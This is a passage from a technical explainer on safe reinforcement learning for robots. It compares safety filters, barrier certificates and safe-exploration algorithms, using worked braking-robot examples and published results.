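S-3PO had zero cost on the six point-robot tasks, a very small cost on the swimmer, and a substantial cost on the walker. ISSA's proof may not cover walking robots. The monitor seems to have had almost no effect on the ant, since TRPO's cost was nearly the same with and without it. S-3PO's zero cost on the ant must then be due mainly to its policy.

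TRPO with ISSA also had small costs on five of the six point-robot tasks. Crowding could explain the costs on the tasks with four or eight obstacles, since the proof allows only one critical obstacle at a time, but not the cost on the task with a single pillar. Sun and colleagues don't give a reason for that cost.

Violations earlier in training are harder to assess. The published tables also list an average cost per step over all of training, but the figures for driving with and without the monitor are identical in every row, so one set was probably copied from the other. For S-3PO with eight pillars, the figure is 0.0002. If it refers to training, the robot touched a pillar on about 1,200 of its six million steps.

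S-3PO needed far fewer interventions than TRPO with ISSA on eight of the nine tasks, but showed no improvement on the walker. The lemma's condition of zero interventions didn't hold on any task. With one hazard, the monitor still corrected the point robot 29 times per 1,000 steps, yet the same policies had no violations without it. This is probably because the index's margin makes ISSA reject many actions that wouldn't have led to a collision.

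### Which parts of the signal matter?

Sun and colleagues ran two further comparisons, both on the point robot with four hazards. In the first, they tried six weights between 0 and 1 for the extra error term in the cost critic, and larger weights led to fewer violations. In the second, they replaced the imaginary cost with the size of the correction and kept the rest of S-3PO the same. The imaginary cost gave a lower violation rate. The second result supports their objection to correction-based penalties, but only for one simple robot on one task.

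Yang, Werner and colleagues combined both signals in a reward that penalises a proposal for how far it breaks the barrier condition, which plays a similar role to the imaginary cost, and for the size of the correction. They could calculate both directly because they had a simplified white-box model of the robot. The next table shows how often their navigation robot reached its goal.

| Training | With monitor | Without monitor |
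|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Monitor and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the policy ran without a monitor, its safety came mostly from the reward. Using the monitor during training prevented violations then, but made little difference to the final policy here. It seemed to help more when random disturbances with a standard deviation of 20% of top speed affected the robot's motion. Policies trained with the monitor then had a success rate of 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for those trained without it. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the monitor, in 73 of 1,000 layouts instead of 10.

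Yang, Werner and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with the monitor and the safety reward, then ran the policy on the real robot without a monitor. The robot steered around obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, where a robot running a policy without the safety training caught its feet and stumbled. The demonstrations show that such a policy can transfer to hardware, but the researchers give no failure rate for the real robot.

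## Can the dynamics be learned without a violation?

ISSA and S-3PO rely on a simulator that predicts how the robot moves. Without one, the agent must learn the dynamics by moving the real robot, and any unfamiliar movement could cause a violation. An agent with no starting knowledge can't rule this out, so researchers give it some, such as a safe policy, a limit on how fast things can change, or recorded data. The recorded data may also contain violations, which researchers often leave out when they count violations during training.

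### Testing outwards from safe decisions

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near inputs that the agent has already measured and grows with distance from them. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use a Gaussian process to model an unknown safety function q, where a decision x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0. The model gives a lower bound l on q that holds with high probability. The agent may try x if some decision z that it already knows to be safe satisfies

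l(z) − L · distance(x, z) ≥ 0,

where L limits how fast q can change.

The braking robot followed this rule when it tested higher and higher speeds, always braking from 1.0 m. In that example, q was the margin left after it stopped, L was 0.75, and the measurements were exact. If measurements can be off by 0.05 m, a measured margin of 0.375 m at 1 m/s gives a lower bound of 0.325 m, which permits speeds up to 1.43 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. If the learner proposes 1.5 m/s, the GoOSE algorithm first tests a permitted speed that provides more information. At 1.4 m/s the true margin is about 0.255 m, so a measurement that matches it gives a lower bound of about 0.205 m and permits speeds up to 1.67 m/s.

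Earlier algorithms measure along the whole edge of the safe region until they have mapped it. GoOSE tests only when an ordinary, unsafe learner proposes a decision whose safety is still unknown. For example, the robot never tests speeds above 1.2 m/s if the learner never proposes them. When decisions depend on earlier ones, GoOSE also excludes any decision that the agent couldn't safely reach and return from.

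Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent takes only safe actions. It needs no data from violations, but it needs a few decisions known to be safe at the start and a correct smoothness assumption. It must also know which states each action leads to, so it has to learn which states are safe, which is easier than learning the dynamics.

### Certifying a policy against a learned model

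CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), the algorithm by Luo and Ma, learns the dynamics as well. It starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward and then repeats four steps:

1. **Collect data.** In each state, the program draws 100 candidate actions from a noisy version of the current policy. It takes one whose predicted next states all lie in a certified region. If there is none, it takes the current policy's own action.
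2. **Learn the dynamics.** Five neural networks learn to predict the next state from all the data so far. CRABS treats their five predictions as the range of possible next states.
3. **Certify the policy.** Another network learns a *barrier certificate* h, a barrier function that shows that the current policy never leaves the region where h ≥ 0.
4. **Improve the policy.** A modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, increases the reward while keeping the policy within the certificate.

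The certificate has to be positive in the starting state s₀ and negative in every forbidden state. The formula for h is meant to guarantee both:

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + e^(F(s) − F(s₀))) − B(s).

F is the network's output, and B is a handwritten penalty that is about zero in allowed states and above 1 in forbidden ones. In the starting state, h is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, whatever the network has learned. However, in the published formula, B reaches 1 only when an angle or position exceeds its limit by 1%, so h can still be positive slightly beyond the limit.

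From any state with h ≥ 0, the policy must also lead only to predicted states with h ≥ 0. CRABS cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so it searches for the worst cases. It keeps 10,000 sample states and moves them towards states where one of the five predicted next states has a very low h. Training then raises h at that predicted next state or lowers it at the state that led there. It also penalises drops in h below its previous values, because the region where h ≥ 0 might otherwise shrink until the agent could no longer explore.

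As with any calibrated model, the region can grow as new data reduce the uncertainty, here by bringing the five networks into agreement. Suppose the networks estimate the robot's braking strength at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4 m/s². The certificate has to hold for the weakest estimate, so at 2 m/s the region ends about 1.09 m from the obstacle. But if the true value is only 3 m/s², all five estimates are too high. The certificate then allows the robot to be 1.1 m from the obstacle at that speed, but the robot would stop 0.43 m from it, violating the constraint.

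Luo and Ma call the five predictions a coarse approximation of a calibrated region and describe calibration itself as an open problem. The five points will almost never include the exact next state, so the method depends on the networks' predictions differing most where their errors are largest, and on the certificate remaining valid despite small errors elsewhere.

### No violations on four small tasks

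The experiments used a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. On three of the four tasks, the best policy has to operate close to the limits.

| Task | What earns reward | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Holding the pendulum upright | Angle within 86° |
| Tilt | Holding it at 24°, the steepest angle at which it can balance | Angle within 86° |
| Move | Moving the cart far from the centre | Pole within 11°, cart within 0.9 units |
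| Swing | Swinging the pole to large angles | Pole within 86°, cart within 0.9 units |

CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task, or 16 runs in total. By the 3/n rule of thumb, this result is still compatible with a violation in up to about 19% of similar runs. The other methods were SAC, CPO, Recovery RL and SQRL, which pretrains a policy on an easier version of the task. Even on the simple pendulum, they needed at least 80 unsafe episodes. SAC earned the most reward on Move and Swing. When Luo and Ma increased its penalty for a violation from 30 to 100, SAC still had about 167 violations, and its reward was sometimes very low.

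Recovery RL and SQRL also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, half of them from a random policy, and the violations in those data didn't count towards their totals. The count of zero for CRABS likewise excludes the run that produced its safe starting policy. In that run, Luo and Ma trained a policy for 100,000 steps with ordinary SAC, which does nothing to prevent violations, checked it every 10,000 steps and chose the first safe version. For Move and Swing, they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe episodes (up to half a million steps), although they describe a setting without earlier data. The experiments therefore show that CRABS can improve a safe policy without violations, but not how to find the first safe policy without them.

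Learning the certificate seems to matter. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they had written by hand, the agent earned little reward and had many violations. But learning the certificate is slow. A typical Swing run took around 60 hours on one graphics processor, including 33 hours to learn the certificate.

Luo and Ma kept the tasks small so that errors in the dynamics model wouldn't dominate the results. They found that the networks need much more data to become accurate on machines with more variables, and that good calibration is also harder to achieve. They suspect that larger problems will require either better dynamics models or a method that tolerates their errors better.

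### Exploring where the model is uncertain

CRABS mostly explores by adding noise to its policy, so it learns about states near its current path. ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues introduced in *ACTSAFE* (2024), deliberately looks for states where the model is uncertain. For a set number of episodes, it ignores the task and solves

maximise the expected total of σ(s, a) along the path

subject to: expected cost ≤ d under every plausible model,

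where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. Afterwards it maximises reward under the same cost limit.

Suppose the braking robot's model allows any braking strength from 3 to 5 m/s². The agent would learn little from stopping 3 m from the obstacle if it has done so many times. It would learn more by braking from 2 m/s when it is 1.05 m away, which is safe with the true brakes but would not be with the weakest brakes the model allows. ActSafe might instead brake at 1.2 m, which is safe under every plausible model and provides new data. Those data could then show that braking at 1.05 m is safe.

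As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the number of exploration episodes the agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach from its safe starting policies. The bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 64.

Their theory assumes Gaussian noise, which can push the robot any distance, although large pushes are extremely unlikely. If a large enough push would cause a violation, no policy can rule one out. The theorem can bound the expected cost, but it can't guarantee exploration without violations.

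In the experiments, ActSafe with a Gaussian process explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs. ActSafe's caution left it with less reward than the unsafe versions.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks, because Gaussian processes are hard to scale to so much data. They consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, without a penalty for violations. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than other methods, but it did not always avoid them completely. In a set of harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the cost limit once.

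### Handing over to a cautious policy

An agent that ignores its task while it explores may earn very little during that time. Wendl and colleagues, who include several of ActSafe's designers, therefore combine exploration with the task. Their algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) starts with a cautious *prior policy*, which might come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. At step t, the agent follows its learned policy only if

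cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action a and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty for model uncertainty. If the condition fails, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the braking robot has a budget of 2 forbidden steps per episode and has already used 0.8 of it in discounted cost. If the discounted future cost is 0.7 and the uncertainty penalty is 0.3, the total is 1.8, so the learned policy continues. If the penalty is 0.6 instead, the total is 2.1 and the prior policy takes over. With a budget of zero, the condition could never hold, so the prior policy would always be in control.

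The learned policy trains on episodes simulated with the learned model. If an action would trigger a handover, the episode ends, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. This encourages the learned policy to avoid handovers when it can earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which is the optimistic part of the method. When simulated episodes did not end at handovers, the agent's costs stayed high on a cart-pole and a simulated race car.

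In addition to their guarantee on expected cost, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret over N episodes is at most on the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N.

Regret here compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy within the budget. Γ, the *maximal information gain*, measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, the bound on average regret would shrink as 1/√N, but doubling Γ multiplies the bound by about 11. Γ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of N for the bound to show that average regret tends to zero. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the reward of its final policy, whereas SOOPER's bound also limits how much reward the agent loses while learning.

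The proof makes the strong assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. The theory also gives the uncertainty penalty a very large weight. With γ = 0.99, four state variables and costs of up to 1 per step, the weight is at least 297β/σ, where σ is the size of the noise and β sets the width of the model's confidence region. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight made the agent more reliably safe but reduced its reward.

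They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Each prior policy was trained under different dynamics from those in the test. The five runs on each task stayed within the cost budget throughout, with costs averaged over 128 episodes at each measurement. SOOPER earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the budget.

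A further test made the goal harder to find by halving its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. Agents that had to learn a policy from scratch did not manage it within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. A learner that started from the prior policy but used a handmade braking rule as its fallback stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. This suggests that a prior policy helps the agent find reward as well as keeping it safe.

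SOOPER also stayed within the budget when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1, although the theory doesn't cover this kind of noise. In another test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. An agent that has to learn the cost from such records needs examples of steps that incur a cost, so collecting the records may already have caused the kind of harm the agent later avoids. On a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its prior policy while keeping the cost within the limit.

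### Learning only how actions change the constraint

A monitor can often make do with much less than a full dynamics model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a network to predict only how an action changes the quantity c that the constraint limits:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

The network calculates g from the current state. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the nearest action that keeps c at or below its limit C:

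a\* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C)/(g·g)).

Consider a robot that sets its own velocity and must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle that is now 0.55 m away. Let c be minus the distance, so C is −0.5. In a step of 0.1 seconds, moving towards the obstacle at 1 m/s raises c by 0.1, and moving sideways doesn't change it, so g is (0.1, 0). If the policy proposes moving at 1 m/s both towards the obstacle and sideways, λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The monitor reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The formula takes almost no computation, but it assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time.

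The prediction has no term for motion that continues without any action. When the braking robot coasts, its action is zero, so the formula predicts no change in distance, although at 2 m/s the distance shrinks by 0.2 m per step. Dalal and colleagues set the limit slightly inside the true one to allow for inertia. That may be enough for a slow robot, but a fast one needs a larger margin.

The training data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended at a time limit or at the first violation, so each task could have had up to 1,000 violations before reinforcement learning began. Dalal and colleagues compare this to a factory where a cautious backup controller takes over when a value leaves its permitted range. They report no violations during reinforcement learning.

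### Bounding the next state with 50 seconds of data

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), Selim, Alanwar and colleagues collect their data without collisions. They drive the robot with random commands for 500 time steps (50 seconds) in an environment with no obstacles.

The BRSL monitor uses recorded data to calculate a region that contains every possible next state. It fits a linear model around the current state and action, then enlarges the prediction to cover the model's errors on the recorded data, the largest possible noise, and behaviour between the recorded points. The allowance for behaviour between points is Lδ/2 in each direction, where L limits how fast the dynamics can change and δ is the greatest distance from any possible state and action to the nearest recorded one. If L is 1 and δ is 0.2, this allowance extends the region by 0.1 on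 each side.

BRSL then works like a predictive safety filter whose plans end with the robot stopped. It calculates a region for each step of the plan, and if any region touches an obstacle, it adjusts the actions to move the regions away. A separate neural-network model helps the agent choose good plans, but errors in that model don't affect safety.

Selim and colleagues prove that the robot never collides if the obstacles stand still and the robot can brake to a stop, perceives all the obstacles correctly, and has correct values for L, δ and the noise limit. But they estimate L from the same data, and 500 points cover little of the space of possible motions. A point robot's motion depends on two velocities and two accelerations, so a grid of 500 points would have fewer than five values for each. The researchers found 500 points sufficient in practice and leave finding the minimum number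 to later work.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision. RTS is an earlier reachability monitor. SAILR switches to a backup policy when the learner's action seems too risky.

| Method | Wheeled robot | Quadrotor | Point robot | Hexarotor in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 48 | 59 | 11.4 | 63 |
| SAILR | 7.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 14 |
| Learned linear safety layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
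| RTS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BRSL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BRSL also had the highest average reward in all four environments. Its average computation time on the wheeled robot and the two drones was 50 to 72 milliseconds, which fits within a control step of 100 milliseconds. With BRSL, the wheeled robot reached its goal in only 57% of episodes, though no other method did better.

The linear safety layer did much better here than in the tests against ISSA, where it barely reduced the cost. The wheeled robot and the quadrotor take velocity commands, which suit the layer's formula. But the layer also prevented collisions on the point robot, which takes acceleration commands, so the type of command doesn't fully explain the difference. The layer's safety seems to depend heavily on the task, and its low computation time is not enough reason to trust it on a new machine.

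### Learning from the run itself

A monitor can also build its model while the agent trains. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses *passive automata learning*, which builds a state machine consistent with a record of past runs. A state machine is a finite list of situations and where each action leads from each one. If an action led to a forbidden situation in a past run, the monitor can block that action when the same situation recurs, and in situations that the state machine treats as equivalent.

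The method needs no system model in advance, and in experiments it prevented undesired exploration and often improved the final controller. It assumes that the same actions by the agent and its environment always have the same result. It also can't reliably predict a danger unlike any in its records, so it doesn't guarantee that a first violation will be avoided. ADVICE, another monitor for black-box systems, has a similar limitation because it needs examples of both safe and unsafe state-action pairs to train the neural network that distinguishes them. It reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

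Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little data could be enough for zero violations in control-affine systems, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, when f, the motion without any action, is completely unknown. They prove that the current state alone is not enough, even if g, the effect of the actions, is known exactly, because the system could be drifting from that state towards danger at any speed. But a record of the last moment, however short, is enough under their assumptions, because it shows how the system moved under the last action.

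Suppose a robot's motor sets its velocity, but an unknown slope adds a drift. The last two readings show that the robot is approaching an obstacle at 0.3 m/s, and the monitor must make it move away at 0.1 m/s or more. The velocity must change by at least 0.4 m/s. If one unit of motor command is known to change the velocity by between 0.5 and 2 m/s, the monitor changes the command by 0.8 units. With the weakest possible motor, the robot then moves away at exactly 0.1 m/s. With the strongest, it moves away at 1.3 m/s, which is abrupt but safe.

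The monitor needs only a known barrier function, the directions in which the actions work, and limits on their strength. It doesn't need stored data or a safe starting policy. In a simulation with one state variable, it acted safely before five adaptive methods had gathered enough data to do so. On a simulated vehicle with four state variables, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm trained with the monitor without violating the constraint. The same kind of algorithm violated the constraint without the monitor, as did CPO. The monitored agent learned about as fast as both.

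The guarantee holds only as the time between measurements approaches zero, and only if the actions can directly change the rate of every state variable by as much as necessary. The braking robot doesn't meet the second condition, because its brakes have limited strength and change its speed immediately but its distance only later. A system that meets it can reverse any dangerous motion at once, so it has no irrecoverable states. The monitor can therefore wait until the last moment to learn which way the system is moving.

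## What happens when the model is wrong or the machine is real?

At 2 m/s, the braking robot can wait until it is 1.0 m from the obstacle before it brakes, provided that its brakes deliver 4 m/s². If the brakes are worn and deliver only 3 m/s², the robot needs 0.67 m to stop. If a monitor still lets it drive up to the 1.0 m line and then brakes fully, it stops 0.33 m from the obstacle, inside the forbidden zone. The monitor approves every action on the way because its safety proof, though valid, assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s².

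A monitor that intervenes earlier can do even worse. With k = 0.5, ISSA's safety index reaches zero at 1.5 m. Suppose the worn brakes deliver three quarters of the commanded braking, while the simulator still predicts the full amount. The policy keeps proposing to coast, and ISSA keeps selecting the gentlest braking that should stop the index from rising. The simulator predicts that the robot will lose 18% of its speed in each step, but it actually loses less than 14%. It stops about 0.13 m from the obstacle. The extra half metre doesn't protect the robot, because ISSA brakes so gently that the robot would use all of that distance even if the brakes worked fully.

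### A margin for model error

The general remedy is to add the model's largest possible error to every prediction. Let x̂ be the predicted next state and x the true one. If the safety index φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, and the prediction is off by at most e, then

φ(x) ≤ φ(x̂) + L·e.

The monitor doesn't know x, but it can calculate the right-hand side. It approves an action only if

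φ(x̂) + L·e ≤ max(φ(current state) − η, 0).

Any action that passes this test also satisfies the original condition on the real robot, as long as the error never exceeds e.

For the braking robot, the simulator predicts that one step of full braking from 2 m/s leaves the robot 0.18 m closer and moving at 1.6 m/s, but it actually ends up 0.185 m closer and moving at 1.7 m/s. The errors of 0.005 in distance and 0.1 in speed add up to 0.105, and since L is 1 here, the margin is also 0.105. The errors change the index by only 0.055, because speed counts for half as much as distance in the index and the general formula doesn't account for this weighting.

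Adding the margin can leave the robot without a safe action. With k = 0.5, full braking at top speed should lower the index by 0.02 per step, much less than the required 0.105. The designer has to raise k to about 0.71, which moves the limit at 2 m/s from 1.5 m to 1.93 m. A designer who knows that only the brakes are uncertain can instead apply ISSA's design rule to the weakest possible brakes, which gives k = 0.67 and a limit of 1.83 m.

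*Robust barrier functions* use the same idea. If an unknown disturbance of size up to ε affects the motion, the condition becomes

∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ‖∇h‖ε ≥ −αh.

At 1.2 m and 2 m/s, with a decay rate of 1, the robot had to brake at 3.6 m/s². If the brakes may deliver 1 m/s² less than commanded, the monitor has to command 4.6 m/s², which exceeds their 4 m/s² limit. The engineer must therefore redefine the safe set for brakes that deliver only 3 m/s², replacing h = d − 0.5 − v²/8 with h = d − 0.5 − v²/6.

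The table shows how much this caution limits performance. The last column gives the highest steady speed under a reachability monitor for the earlier warehouse example, in which the robot sees 1.5 m ahead.

| Weakest brakes allowed for | Exact limit at 2 m/s | Index limit at 2 m/s | Highest steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 3.8 m/s² | 1.03 m | 1.55 m | 2.4 m/s |
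| 3 m/s² | 1.17 m | 1.83 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.50 m | 2.50 m | 1.8 m/s |

Assuming the worst-case error restricts a robot with working brakes as much as one with faulty brakes, which is a good reason to measure the error instead.

### Errors from the time step

A monitor can also go wrong with a perfect simulator, as in the toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where ISSA checked 0.00001 seconds ahead on a robot that moved in steps of 0.01 seconds. Over one step of length Δt, the index changes by

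φ̇·Δt + terms of order Δt².

A monitor that checks just an instant ahead includes only the first term. The robot's step was 1,000 times as long as the monitor's, so the leading omitted term was about a million times as large.

The toy robot sets its speed and turning rate directly. Its index depends on how close the robot would pass to the obstacle's centre if it kept its current heading. This distance doesn't change in proportion to the heading angle, so holding a turn for 0.01 seconds doesn't have exactly 1,000 times the effect of holding it for 0.00001 seconds.

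Zhao and colleagues suggest an extra boundary layer σ\* for real controllers, which has the same form as the margin for model error:

φ(next state) ≤ max(φ(current state) − η, 0) − σ\*.

The layer must cover the distance the robot can lose in one step, as σ does in the design rule for finite steps. Cutting the braking robot's step from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds would shrink this distance from 20 cm to 2 cm, but would also leave the monitor less time to search for a safe action. Zhao and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work.

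### Learning what the equations leave out

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, start with imperfect equations and learn the error while the agent trains. Their method, RL-CBF, describes the system as

next state = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s).

The engineer supplies f and g, and d is the unknown error. After each step, the program subtracts the prediction from the measured next state to obtain one sample of d. A Gaussian process turns these samples into an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The monitor then uses a quadratic program to find the smallest correction that satisfies

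predicted h − k_δ·|p|·σ ≥ (1 − η)·(current h) − ε.

The barrier function h is linear with slopes p, and the prediction includes μ. The factor k_δ sets the confidence level, which is about 95% for k_δ = 2. The slack ε lets the program return an answer when no action is safe enough, and a penalty of around 10¹² discourages its use otherwise.

For example, a robot that sets its own velocity might be 0.7 m from an obstacle on an unknown slope, with h = d − 0.5 and η = 0.5. The Gaussian process estimates that the slope carries the robot 0.03 m closer in each 0.1 s step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The monitor allows an approach speed of 0.5 m/s. When more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.001 m, it allows 0.68 m/s.

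Cheng and colleagues prove that if the program never needs slack, the system stays in its safe set with probability 1 − δ. If it needs slack of up to ε, the system may leave the set, but only as far as h = −ε/η. With η = 0.5, slack of 0.05 m could put the robot 0.1 m inside the forbidden zone. The theorem requires a valid safe set from the start, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption because such sets are hard to compute. The probability 1 − δ also needs careful interpretation, because two standard deviations give 95% confidence in a single prediction, but forward invariance requires the bound to hold at every step.

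RL-CBF had no violations in tests on two simulated tasks with two learning algorithms. In one task, a pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, and the model overstated its mass and length by 40%. In the other, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours. Its model of its own car was crude, its models of the nearby drivers were inaccurate, and every car's acceleration was noisy. Without the monitor, the same learning algorithms had collisions in almost all car trials, even late in training.

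RL-CBF's theorem assumes that the model error d(s) depends on the state but not on the action. This covers a slope but not worn brakes, because the error they cause grows with the braking command. The pendulum test also falls outside the theorem, since the model's mass and length are 40% too high and the motor's true effect is therefore about 2.7 times what the model predicts. RL-CBF still prevented violations in that test, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

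### Learning the whole model

Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, do without equations altogether. Their uncertainty-aware implicit safe set algorithm (UAISSA) replaces ISSA's simulator with a Gaussian process trained before the agent starts to learn. It prepares the monitor in four steps:

1. Lay a grid over all possible states.
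2. In each grid state, find an action that makes the robot approach the obstacle more slowly or retreat faster by a required amount, and record the next state.
3. Fit the Gaussian process and check whether the grid is fine enough for its uncertainty. If it isn't, use a finer grid and start again.
4. Calculate from the data how large k must be for a safe action to exist in every state, including those between grid points.

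The recorded data are therefore most accurate where the monitor needs them, near actions that work. During training, the monitor searches for safe actions as ISSA does, but it tests the upper bound

U = φ(μ) + L·β·σ

instead of φ itself. This is the general margin, with β·σ as the limit on the error. Here μ is the predicted next state, σ its uncertainty, and β a factor that depends on the desired confidence.

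Under the theorem, if φ is at or below zero, it stays there at the next step with probability 1 − δ. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, noise-free measurements, and known limits on how fast the dynamics and distances can change. In every state, some action must also be able to improve the rate at which the distance changes. On a real machine, someone would have to collect a transition from every grid state, including fast approaches to an obstacle. With a robot arm, they could remove the obstacle first.

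Zhao and colleagues tested the full theory on a simulated two-joint arm that had to avoid a wall. The grid produced 2,516 samples and k = 2.54. In two runs of 2,000 steps, the true index stayed below its upper bound and the monitor always found a safe action. With an arbitrary k of 0.1, many states had no safe action. The number of samples stayed manageable partly because the joints could turn no faster than 0.1 radians per second. Finer grids give tighter bounds but need more data, and the computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of samples.

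That requirement rules out the method for the Safety Gym robots, so Zhao and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process, a neural-network approximation, for them instead. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds. On four tasks with five training runs each, PPO with UAISSA had about 1% as many violations as PPO alone, with comparable reward. ISSA had no violations on similar tasks when it could query the true simulator instead of a learned model.

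### Why a Gaussian-process bound can be wrong

A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on an assumption about how quickly the unknown function can change. The main setting is the *lengthscale*, the distance over which the function's values remain similar. Suppose someone has measured the robot's braking strength only at 1 m/s, where it was 4 m/s², and that without data the model predicts 4 m/s² at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The lengthscale then determines the standard deviation of the prediction at 2 m/s.

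| Lengthscale | Two-standard-deviation range at 2 m/s | Braking line for the weakest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.4 to 5.6 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| 5 m/s | 3.6 to 4.4 m/s² | 1.06 m |

If the brakes weaken at higher speeds and deliver 3 m/s² at 2 m/s, the second range is wrong. A robot that relies on it starts braking 1.06 m from the obstacle and stops 0.39 m away. The single measurement fits both lengthscales equally well, so it doesn't determine which is right.

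The usual practice is to choose the lengthscale that makes the observed data most likely. With little data, many lengthscales fit almost as well, and the chosen one may be much too long. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) measured how often test points fell outside the error bounds. The next table shows the results.

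| Data set | Training points | Standard method | Method of Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric CO₂ | 50 | 11% | 0% |
| Atmospheric CO₂ | 300 | 1% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 4% | 1% |
| Robot arm | 850 | 98% | 8% |
| Robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | 1% |

More data helped with CO₂, which has one input, but hardly at all with the robot arm, which has 21. The robot-arm figures may overstate the problem, because the test compares predictions with measured values, which can include sensor noise that a bound on the underlying function doesn't cover. Even so, the standard bound would have given a monitor that relied on it almost no protection.

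One remedy is to calculate a range of plausible lengthscales and use the shortest for the error bound, so that uncertainty grows quickly away from the data. In 100 simulated runs of a motor-driven arm with only ten training points, this gave the required tracking accuracy, while the standard method did not. However, this remedy still requires a prior belief about which lengthscales are plausible.

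The programs that people run also differ from what the theorems prescribe. Capone and colleagues note that the theoretical values of β are usually too conservative to be practical, and that many safety-critical applications set it to 2 instead. They do the same in their own tests. Bounds based on reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are also common, require a limit on the complexity of the unknown function. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) points out that researchers usually have to use heuristics to approximate the constants involved. SOOPER's proof assumes that such a limit is known, although its experiments use neural networks. CRABS has a similar calibration problem with its five networks.

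### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Engineers often prepare robots for the real world with *domain randomisation*. They train a policy in many copies of a simulator, each with different friction, masses or motor strengths. The straightforward way to add a safety constraint is to limit the average cost over all copies. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average can underestimate the real cost. For instance, a robot that always brakes at 1.0 m is safe in every copy with brakes of at least 4 m/s². If the real brakes deliver 3 m/s², it violates the constraint on every approach, even if its average cost in simulation was low.

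They prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) · average gap,

where the gap is the difference between the simulated and real next states, and L measures how strongly the state affects future cost. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the gap is 99L, so small errors in each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

Nobody can calculate the gap between the simulator and the real robot without data from the robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators. At each training step, it simulates the same action in several copies of the simulator and adds λ times the variance of the predicted next states to the cost. It leaves the rest of the training program unchanged. In tests with three simulated robots, eight copies were enough to stay within the cost limit.

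The penalty teaches the braking robot to brake earlier and more gently, which also leaves it some braking force in reserve. Coasting gives the same result whatever the brakes are like, so it incurs no penalty. If the copies differ in the share of the commanded braking that they deliver, their predicted speeds differ more when the robot brakes harder. Braking half as hard takes twice as many steps, but each step has a quarter of the variance, so the total penalty is halved.

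The method can't detect an error that all the copies share. If none of them includes a slope, they will all make the same wrong prediction. The safety theorem therefore assumes that λ is large enough for the penalty to exceed the true gap, and the designer has to choose λ by experiment. The theorem limits only the expected total cost, and the budget for that cost is above zero.

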